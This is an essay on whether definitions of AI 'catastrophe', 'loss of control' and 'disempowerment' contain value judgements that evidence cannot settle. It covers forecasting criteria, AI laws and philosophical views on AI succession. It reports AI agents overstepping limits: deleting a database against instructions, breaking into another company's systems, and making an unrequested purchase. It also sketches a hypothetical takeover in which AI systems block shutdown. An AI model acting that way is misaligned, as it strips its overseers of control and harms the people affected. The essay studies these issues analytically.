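# Value judgements in the definitions of AI "catastrophe", "loss of control" and "disempowerment", and whether evidence can settle claims that use them

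## What does it take to settle a claim about an AI catastrophe?

Researchers and policymakers who worry about advanced AI use a few recurring terms for the outcomes they fear. A "catastrophe" is, roughly, harm on an enormous scale. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. "Disempowerment" means that humanity loses its power, usually to those systems. Forecasters estimate the probability of each, and people on both sides of the debate over regulating AI appeal to them. Each term has several competing definitions, many of which seem to contain a judgement about what is valuable. This raises the questions of how anyone would establish that one of these outcomes had happened, and whether more data about AI would be enough to do it.

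### The comfortable case

Suppose that in 2075 the median household in every country has five times the real income of a median household in a rich country today. Most people live past ninety and stay healthy for nearly all of that time. Paid work is optional. Nobody goes hungry, the police treat people decently, and people marry, travel, worship and write novels much as they do now.

In a hypothetical future, AI systems make all the large decisions. They set taxes and interest rates, allocate land and energy, choose which research goes ahead and command what remains of the armed forces. Parliaments still meet and give advice, which the systems often take, but their votes are not binding. Humans cannot reverse this arrangement, because the systems run the power stations, chip factories and weapons, and would stop any shutdown attempt without hurting anyone. People know that the systems are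 in charge and that this cannot be reversed.

It is at least coherent to suppose that humanity could lose its influence over the course of civilisation while people keep decent daily lives. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats these two kinds of loss as separate matters. He points out that an AI system could direct human labour simply by growing rich and hiring people, which need not do much damage to their capacity to build good day-to-day lives and might even add to it. To stop humans from becoming a threat, the system might only have to restrict a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Bales is not predicting such a world, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

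A development economist and a political scientist who argued in 2026 over the claim "AI will disempower humanity by 2075" could both live to see the result and still disagree. They could have the same data on income, mortality and who decided what, and agree that a revolt would have no chance of succeeding. The economist thinks the claim turned out false, because people have more power over their own lives than any earlier generation had, and calling them disempowered trivialises what the word meant to the poor of 2026. The political scientist thinks it turned out true, because humanity lives by permission, however generous, if it cannot change its own future. Neither has overlooked anything or doubts the other's figures, so more measurement would not settle the disagreement.

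### What a resolution criterion does

Forecasters try to prevent this sort of quarrel by writing a resolution criterion: a rule, fixed in advance, for which observable facts will make a claim count as true and which will make it count as false. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters who take part accept them as the basis of their scores. Its standard is that a community of readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies the terms. "When will the United States collapse?" fails. Metaculus prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. People who could never agree on what a collapse is can look up a score. (Somebody still has to judge American freedom in order to produce it, but the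 forecasters don't.)

One reason to insist that an outsider be able to apply the rule without further judgement is that forecasts are scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. Tetlock (2015) explains in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the tournament used Brier scores, which reward people for reporting the probabilities they really hold. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gave disempowerment a 30% probability. If the economist rules on the question, the outcome is 0 and the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If the political scientist rules, the outcome is 1 and the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49. The penalty differs by a factor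 of more than five, although the forecast and the world are the same in both cases. Metaculus makes the general complaint that when careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them gets a bad score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast is poor information because its contributors were answering different questions.

Tetlock wants a rigorous question to pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question without asking what the questioner meant. In the comfortable case, a clairvoyant would see every tax rate and every failed shutdown, but would still have to ask what "disempowered" meant.

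One of Tetlock's forecasting questions had a criterion that evidence could settle. It asked whether the Swiss or French medical teams investigating Yasser Arafat's death would find evidence of polonium in his body. Some people with strong views instead answered the question of whether Israel had killed him. By Tetlock's account, evidence of polonium did turn up, and the best forecasters had already considered several ways it could have got there. The tournament could score everyone on the test results without deciding whether Israel was responsible. A question about "disempowerment" includes the charged word itself, so evidence can't settle it until someone decides what to measure.

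Questions precise enough to settle may not, however, be the ones policymakers want answered. They want to know whether China will become more aggressive, and Tetlock concedes that this question is too vague for a forecasting tournament. He proposes asking clusters of smaller questions that bear on it, such as questions about clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights and defence spending. At the same session, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a series of such events may not amount to aggression. Tetlock agreed that it need not, and claimed only that the answers should shift the debate one way or the other. As a fallback, he described having forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will later say that Russia has become more aggressive. Metaculus does something similar for its most important questions, using a "Resolution Council" of one or more people with the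 authority to decide. Outsiders can check how a panel voted, but its members still have to use their own judgement, and a panel of development economists might well rule differently on the comfortable case from a panel of political scientists.

### Why claims fail to resolve

Sometimes a claim can't be settled because the facts are missing. For example, people might dispute whether an AI system or a human operator gave the command that blacked out a city, after a fire destroyed the logs that would have settled it. Metaculus resolves such questions as "Ambiguous", a label it reserves for cases where reports conflict or the expected source has stopped reporting. For the largest risks, the facts may also arrive too late to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on running forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, warns that a rigorous answer to the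 most policy-relevant questions may take decades.

In other cases the facts are known, but it is unclear what the word covers. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a forecasting company's guide for its users, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, three events that may be months apart. Metaculus would annul a question like that because its wording is ambiguous, even though the facts are clear. The question's writer can easily fix it by specifying "a member of the public pays for a ride", since hardly anyone has strong views about which of the three events counts as expansion.

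The economist and the political scientist disagree about values, so stipulating a definition does not settle their dispute. They could easily write one, but any definition that covers the comfortable case decides the dispute in favour of one of them. If the rule is "humanity is disempowered when humans cannot overrule AI systems on large decisions", the political scientist wins, and the economist will reply that this is the wrong thing to care about. On Metaculus's scheme this would presumably count as a case for annulment, just like the Waymo question. But the people arguing about Waymo accept a stipulated meaning with relief, while the economist and the political scientist argue about whether the stipulated meaning is the right one.

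Disagreement about values, the subject here, seldom occurs on its own. An argument over whether a company lost control of a model could involve lost logs, a vague term and a difference over how much human oversight matters. It takes some work to find out which of these is preventing agreement.

### Some terms from philosophy

An evaluative judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, legitimate, harmful or important, rather than a description of how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* classes "square", "beer" and "unequal in income" as descriptive terms and "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" as evaluative ones. Two people can agree on the size of an income gap while one finds it outrageous and the other harmless. The distinction is not sharp ("honest" could be classed as either), and it differs from the distinction between fact and opinion,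 because some philosophers hold that there are facts about what is good. When the two observers of the comfortable case "agree on every fact", they agree on every non-evaluative description. If there are also moral facts, one observer may be mistaken, but more descriptive evidence, such as another table of incomes, would not show which.

Some concepts seem to both describe and evaluate, and philosophers have called them thick since Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The standard example is "cruel". The word "bad" is thin because it condemns an act and reveals almost nothing else about it. "Cruel" also condemns, but it applies only if somebody causes suffering, or at least looks on unmoved, so a late tax return can be bad but not cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams held that the application of thick concepts is both "guided by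 the world" and "action-guiding". The state of the world determines whether an act is cruel, and its being cruel often gives someone a reason to stop it. Philosophers still dispute whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or only of how people normally use it.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) introduced the term "essentially contested concept" for concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". People who dispute whether a painting is in oils or tempera will normally agree on what those words mean, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art are likely to be disputing the proper use of "work of art" itself. Another of Gallie's examples is democracy, which can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that every citizen has an equal chance of political leadership, or that citizens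 take a continuous part in political life. Someone who puts elections first will deny that a one-party state with lively village assemblies is a democracy, while someone who puts participation first may deny that a country is one if its citizens vote every five years and take no other part in politics.

Gallie requires more than disagreement before he calls a concept essentially contested. The concept must praise an achievement with several parts that people can rank differently, and changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria. To rule out cases where people are only using one word for two things, he adds that all sides must trace their use back to a common model (for democracy, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality),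 and that their rivalry should plausibly help to develop what the model began. He thought that no argument could end such disputes, but that respectable arguments sustained them.

The terms "value-free" and "value-neutral" are easy to confuse. A definition is value-free if it contains no evaluative words, and value-neutral if it does not favour one ethical or political view over its rivals. For example, defining poverty as "an income below three dollars a day" is value-free but not value-neutral, because it favours the view that poverty is about money over the view that it is about being unable to appear in public without shame. "Lacking what a decent life requires" contains an evaluative word, "decent", but is value-neutral because it leaves open what a decent life requires. A statistician could not use it until someone specified those requirements. People may also have ethical reasons for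 wanting a value-free definition, such as keeping officials from moralising about who deserves help.

### Where the words do practical work

Legislators now write duties about "catastrophic" AI risk into law, usually with a threshold of deaths or damage. AI companies publish policies on what they will do before their models become too dangerous to control. Researchers ask experts for the probability that AI will disempower humanity or wipe it out, and others cite the answers to support spending and regulation. Suppose half the experts in a survey understand "disempowerment" as the economist does and half as the political scientist does. Only some of their probabilities then include the comfortable case, and a reader who sees only the median cannot tell how much of the spread comes from different expectations about AI.

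One response is to ask only about extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) and drew from the interviews 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. They rated each question by how much its answer would reveal about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has defended this kind of restriction. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, he prefers to keep "existential risk" for extinction because people agree far more readily on what extinction is than on which futures would be as bad. He classes other bad outcomes as "societal-scale risks", so that people can work on them without first settling whether they are worse than extinction. The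 same essay notes that even extinction can be hard to define. If everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind, it is not obvious that humanity would still exist.

That division of labour seems sensible, and it makes one question much easier to resolve. In the comfortable case everybody is alive, so both observers accept that a forecast of extinction by 2075 was false. They still have their original disagreement, which was not about extinction.

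## What counts as a catastrophe?

There are two main ways of defining a catastrophe. Legislators, AI companies and forecasters usually count deaths or dollars and set a threshold above which the harm is catastrophic. Philosophers who study threats to humanity's whole future usually ask how much value the world would lose. The people who set the thresholds also had to decide what matters, though only the philosophers' definitions openly refer to what is good.

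### Counting deaths and dollars

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of general-purpose AI models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two harms. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

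- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

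New York's legislature used almost the same words in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The act was signed on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker *New York S 8828* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states had earlier considered a higher number of victims. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of a draft of SB 53 gives a threshold of more than 100 people, and Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) gives 100 or more for the New York bill as first passed. The $1 billion figure stayed the same. Evidence could show how many incidents each threshold would cover, but not which incidents deserve to be called catastrophic. California's legislators may have seen it this way too, since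 they told a state agency to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year in light of new evidence but did not include "catastrophic risk".

OpenAI defines "severe harm" differently in two of its policies. In its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the term means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose this high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). There, "severe harm" includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

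OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model on 1 September. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used similar magnitudes of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also required that an AI model directly caused the devastation, and that the devastation would not have occurred without the model.

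Forecasters have used a far higher threshold. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of 10% of humanity within five years. That is now more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the number in the state laws. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so a forecast of extinction could be correct even if a few thousand people survived in bunkers. A later study by the same institute also considered a long collapse in economic output or population.

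### Where values enter the count

A threshold set in deaths and dollars misses other kinds of loss. Suppose an AI system manipulated voters so effectively that a country's elections no longer reflected what its citizens wanted. No one would have to die, and the economy might grow. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop testing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. A year later, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference, in its governance framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy the European Union's code of practice, but it still thought that monitoring after release was probably the better way to deal with it. Whether election manipulation belongs on the same list as nerve agents is partly a judgement about how much self-government matters.

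Counting in dollars also gives more weight to the losses of people who own more. Imagine that an AI system, acting on its own, hacked the controls of several dams and caused floods that destroyed 300,000 houses worth $3,000 each. The damage would be $900 million, so the floods would fall below the threshold in both states if no more than 50 people died or were seriously injured. The damage from wrecking one large data centre could exceed the dollar threshold. However, neither state counts a drop in the value of shares, a loss that falls mostly on the wealthy, as lost property.

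The two halves of each threshold imply a rough exchange rate between people and money. In the state laws, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million per person. In the earlier Californian draft it was $10 million. OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply about $100 million per person. It would be unfair to treat these figures as prices for a life, because the drafters joined the two conditions with "or" and the thresholds don't add the two kinds of loss together. As a result, an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither condition in the state laws, while one with no deaths and $1.1 billion in damage meets one of them. Most people would probably think the first incident was worse. The laws also count a serious injury the same as a death.

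Deciding whether a model "contributed" to a death requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. California and New York exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, unless its only source is another large AI model. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Both approaches keep recent AI models out of the baseline. If a company instead compared each new model with last year's, it might find only a small increase in danger each time and never cross its own threshold, even as the total danger grew enormously. Either baseline can be defended, and the choice between them depends on how much of the total danger a developer should be held responsible for.

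It also matters which harms a definition counts together. If AI systems acting alone stole $1 million from each of 5,000 companies in unrelated thefts, the loss would be $5 billion, but no single incident would be catastrophic under the state laws. The tournament's five-year window has a similar effect. A famine that killed 1.5% of humanity every year for twenty years would kill about a quarter of the population without killing 10% in any five-year period.

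Finally, both states exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions, perhaps because the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate federal agencies. A lawful federal military operation in which an AI model helped to kill ten thousand people would therefore not count as a catastrophe, even though the same deaths could count if a criminal gang caused them.

### Losing a good future

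Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found no consensus on how to define an existential risk. Most scholars include extinction, but few limit the definition to it. Some add the collapse of civilisation, or suffering on an astronomical scale. They report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes existential risks from other global catastrophes by scope and severity. An existential risk affects nearly all future generations and either kills people or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. A pandemic might match an existential risk in scope or severity but not both.

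Bostrom's best-known definition of an existential risk, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" is a value judgement. Without it, a permanent global prison whose technology kept improving would count as fulfilling humanity's potential for development. The definition also differs in substance from the test of severity, because in the comfortable case quality of life has risen, but somebody could still think that the most desirable futures were gone.

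Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The word "desirable" is gone, but "potential" still implies a value judgement, because losing the potential to build a billion torture chambers would not be a catastrophe. Ord is thinking of the futures that remain open to humanity, and he leaves it to others to specify how those futures determine its potential. One simple option he mentions is to look at the best future available. An event would then be an existential catastrophe if the best future humanity could reach afterwards was worth a small fraction of the best it could have reached before.

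*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, instead defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing. The expected value is 50. A dictatorship then takes over the world, and the chance of the good future falls to 1%. The best available future is still worth 100, so on the simple measure of potential, humanity has lost nothing. But the expected value has fallen from 50 to 1, a loss of 98%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

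Hilary Greaves surveys such choices in *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024). She asks whether to judge an event by how the future turns out or by its prospects at the time, and, for definitions that use expected value, whose or what kind of probabilities to use. If the dictatorship collapses by luck after a century and the good future follows, someone who judges by results will say that there was never a catastrophe, while someone who judges by prospects will say that humanity escaped one. Forecasts of catastrophe are therefore hard to settle, because judging by results could mean waiting for the rest of history, and judging by prospects requires agreeing on the probabilities first.

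People who agree on the probabilities must still decide how to value the outcomes. "Value" is an openly evaluative word, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not specify what it includes. A utilitarian might count the total happiness of everyone who will ever live, while a republican might give self-government a large share of the total. Both can use the same formula and disagree about which large events count as catastrophes.

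### Four outcomes

The table applies four criteria to four outcomes. It assumes that an AI model carried out the cyberattack on its own and that the attack damaged property. It also assumes that a model gave expert-level help in creating the pandemic pathogen and that the pandemic killed its victims within two years.

| Outcome | California and New York laws | OpenAI's "severe harm" | The tournament's catastrophe | Ord's existential catastrophe |
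|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack costs $2 billion and kills nobody | Yes | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills 5% of humanity | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not, if civilisation recovers |
| The comfortable case | Probably not | No | No | Disputed |
| Humans die out and AI successors flourish | Yes if an attack kills them, no if they stop having children | Same as for the laws | Same as for the laws | Disputed |

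The differences in the top two rows mostly reflect different purposes. A pandemic that killed 5% of humanity would kill more than 400 million people, a share close to the highest estimates for the 1918 influenza. The tournament's question writers would not have called that minor, but they wanted a label for something rarer and worse, while California wanted a threshold low enough to make companies prepare. People can therefore keep all four labels and say which one they mean. Ord's criterion gives "probably not" because it compares the deaths with the whole future. The astronomer Carl Sagan once estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. By that estimate, 400 million deaths are less than a millionth of the lives at stake.

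The comfortable case is harder to classify. Criteria that count deaths or economic damage are unlikely to cover it, because people are alive and richer than ever. The state laws might apply if the AI systems had seized the power stations from their owners, since that could count as a loss of property worth far more than $1 billion, but this would be a strange reason to call the end of human self-government a catastrophe. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on whether a future that humans do not direct can still fulfil humanity's potential, and the economist and the political scientist would disagree about that.

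Someone could apply the state laws and Ord's definition correctly and get opposite answers in every row. They would have to think that the comfortable case wastes humanity's potential because unfeeling machines are in control, and that conscious AI successors would fulfil that potential. Under Ord's definition, they would then count the world where everyone is alive and well as an existential catastrophe, but not the world where AI systems have killed everyone.

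### Extinction and AI successors

Many readers will find that last judgement monstrous. The older question of what makes human extinction bad, apart from the deaths, helps explain how anyone could reach it.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. If AI systems killed everyone, it would be the worst possible massacre, made worse if the victims knew that nobody would survive them. But there would be nothing to regret if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died peacefully in old age. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepts this and concludes that people have no duty to keep the species going. An equivalence theorist could agree that voluntary extinction destroys humanity's long-term potential but deny that anything bad has happened. Ord's definition is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it counts the loss of future generations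 as a catastrophe in itself.

Further-loss views hold that extinction is bad for additional reasons. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends all future good. Some who agree point to the happy lives that would never begin. Samuel Scheffler gives a reason that does not depend on adding up lives. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and songs, friendships and jokes would end with humanity. On further-loss views, even a painless and voluntary extinction could be a tragedy.

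Pro-extinctionists think that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. In the best-known argument for this view, David Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. An empty world would therefore have an advantage and no disadvantages. Other pro-extinctionists point to the amount of human suffering or to the harm that people do to other species. Nearly all of them condemn killing, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children. They would agree that an AI system that killed everyone had done something terrible, but not that the world afterwards was worse for having no people in it. If somebody expects the future to contain more bad than good, its expected value is negative, and a peaceful extinction would be a gain under Cotton-Barratt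 and Ord's formula.

People who welcome AI successors usually start from the more optimistic premise that the future could be wonderful even if the beings who enjoy it are not human. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described future machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Derek Shiller gives a more careful argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, and that it may become possible to design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives. If it does, he concludes, humanity should make way for them.

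Some definitions allow this conclusion. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include AI systems. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), extend "human" to descendants with comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" may therefore want quite different outcomes.

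One reply is that the successors might not be conscious, even though the phrase "flourishing AI successors" implies that they are. Bostrom raised this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined a society with enormous technical achievements and nobody to benefit from them. If the machines feel nothing, then on most views their future contains little or no value, and the extinction is a catastrophe after all.

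Another reply concerns how the humans came to disappear. Shiller's argument requires that the people who make way lose comparatively little, and people killed in an AI attack would lose far more than that. All eight billion would have a complaint against whoever killed them, whatever happened next. I find it hard to see how the quality of the successors' lives could remove that complaint, and defenders of a gradual, voluntary succession need not say that it does. In their view, the argument supports at most a world in which people choose to have fewer children and machines take their place.

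A third group of critics would object even to that. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought people could properly side with their own kind without proving that humans are the most valuable beings in the universe. Scheffler's remarks about wanting valued things to last suggest a similar view. A grandmother may reasonably care that there will be no grandchildren, even if machines will write better songs than they would have. Defenders of succession reply that loyalty to a species looks like loyalty to a race, since both seem to favour some beings over others for reasons unconnected with what their lives are like. Williams denied that the two were alike, partly because humans have no other point of view from which to value things.

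The tournament's criterion for extinction avoids this argument. An observer could count the surviving humans and, if there were fewer than 5,000, mark the forecast as true. To apply Ord's criterion, someone would have to establish whether the successors were conscious, for which there is no agreed test, and then decide whether their good lives could replace human ones.

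## When has control over an AI system been lost?

Published definitions of "loss of control" differ so much that one event can meet some of them and fail others, even when nobody disputes what happened. Whether people can stop an AI system is a factual question, which an engineer could test without deciding what makes a future good. This makes loss of control look more factual than catastrophe, but the definitions also contain other conditions.

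### Five definitions

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, loss of control means risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. A company that could switch a model off at any moment but couldn't get it to follow instructions would have lost control of it. The definition contains no openly condemnatory words, but "reliably" requires a judgement about what is at stake. For example, a model that follows 99 instructions out of 100 is reliable enough to recommend films but not to run a dialysis machine.

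Under the code's guidance, companies that are unsure how to read the list of risks should consider the probability and severity of harm. The code treats a significant impact on the EU market, one that can spread at scale, as an essential characteristic of the risks it covers, but treats being difficult or impossible to reverse as only a contributing one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts far more weight on irreversibility. Its definition requires that general-purpose AI systems are no longer under "anyone's control", and that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this wording didn't settle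 whether control counted as lost when regaining it was very difficult but possible. The new wording includes such cases, but somebody now has to judge what is "extremely costly". For example, hospitals might depend on a network of AI systems that nobody controls any longer, and shutting it down might kill 300 patients. A health minister might call that extremely costly. Someone who expects the network to be much harder to stop next year might disagree, even if they accept the same estimate of deaths.

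Under the report's definition, control is lost only if the AI system is outside "anyone's control". If a general stole a system and used it to seize power, everyone else would lose their say, but this would not count as a loss of control because the general would still control the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to "human control" instead and keeps the older condition that there be no clear path to regaining it. It explicitly includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, so the AI systems need not resist anybody.

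The US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which lists seven kinds of behaviour and requires only one. The list includes acting against instructions, breaking rules, operating beyond the system's intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the last item, which covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English. A court might take the word "otherwise" to imply that the first six kinds of behaviour must harm humanity too, and the bill would then cover very little that AI systems have done so far.

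Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use more openly evaluative words in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI system that acts autonomously, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" results. "Adequately" and "catastrophic" both require a value judgement, and "potentially" makes the definition harder to apply, because most failures could have been worse. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend that governments agree on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

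California's SB 53 lists evasion of control among the routes to a "catastrophic risk" and, as Stix and colleagues note, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This condition makes a value judgement about which harms matter, even though it contains no evaluative word. It would exclude a case in which a model escaped its developer for a month and read everybody's medical records without injuring anyone.

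### A deleted database and a break-in

Two real incidents show how much these definitions differ. Stix and colleagues describe one in which a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped an entire production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. In the other, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before OpenAI found out and moved to contain them.

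| Definition | Evaluative wording | The deleted database | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | "Reliably"; severity of harm, in the guidance | Yes if read literally, probably not with the guidance | Yes if read literally, arguable with the guidance |
| 2026 safety report | "Extremely costly" | No | Probably not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Harmful to humanity" | Yes, unless every item requires harm | Yes, unless every item requires harm |
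| Somani and colleagues | "Adequately"; "catastrophic" | Probably not | Arguable |
| SB 53's incident category | None, but requires death or injury | Not without an injury | Not without an injury |

Stix and colleagues discuss the database incident because it could make the EU code's definition seem too broad. The user plainly could not "reliably direct" the agent. The same was true when OpenAI's agent Operator bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. But Stix and colleagues argue that the code's drafters probably didn't mean to include such cases, since neither incident had a significant effect on the European market. They worry that if people call every case of an agent misbehaving a loss of control, serious cases will be ignored. Under the international report's definition, the database incident was clearly not a loss of control, because regaining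 control was simple.

The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. The agents attacked a company outside their test, so OpenAI was not reliably directing them. But if OpenAI could contain them without extreme cost, the incident does not meet the international report's condition. Under RAND's definition, the answer depends on what else the agents could have done, and people who agree on what they did may disagree widely about that.

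Most of this looks like a disagreement about scope. A regulator who wants early warnings has reason to prefer a wide definition, while an emergency planner who wants to avoid frequent alarms has reason to prefer a narrow one. They could agree to call any serious disobedience a "control failure" and reserve "loss of control" for cases that nobody can end without unacceptable harm or expense. They would then have little left to argue about in the database case, just as people stop arguing about whether Waymo has expanded to London once they agree on which event counts as expansion.

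New labels might not end the argument about Hugging Face. Two engineers who had both read the full logs could still disagree about why the intrusion was bad. One might think it was bad because Hugging Face lost time and money, and because agents that do this might do something worse. The other might think that something had already gone wrong when AI agents attacked a company that no human had told them to attack, even if Hugging Face had lost nothing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and finds both attitudes. On the more common view, losing control puts a system in a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. Others count the loss of control itself as a harm, alongside financial loss and loss of life. A full audit of the damage could change the first engineer's mind about how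 bad the intrusion was, but it wouldn't address the second engineer's objection.

Under a wide definition of loss of control, developers have to report many trivial incidents, while under a narrow one the public may never hear of a failure that ended well only by luck. Data on past incidents can show how often each outcome would occur. Those frequencies don't settle how many needless reports one early warning is worth, and a developer and a member of the public might reasonably disagree about that.

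### Putting a price on lost control

Stix and colleagues tried to make the term more precise by searching 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could cause some outcome. They found 40 such scenarios that also fit at least one of four definitions: the EU code's, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, or those in the 2025 editions of the international report and the Singapore Consensus. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, either from published figures or with a rough calculation of their own. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others involve engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation.

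They then placed the 12 on a graph. One axis is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the system and the harmful process it has started. They measured both by economic impact, and distinguished three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
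- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

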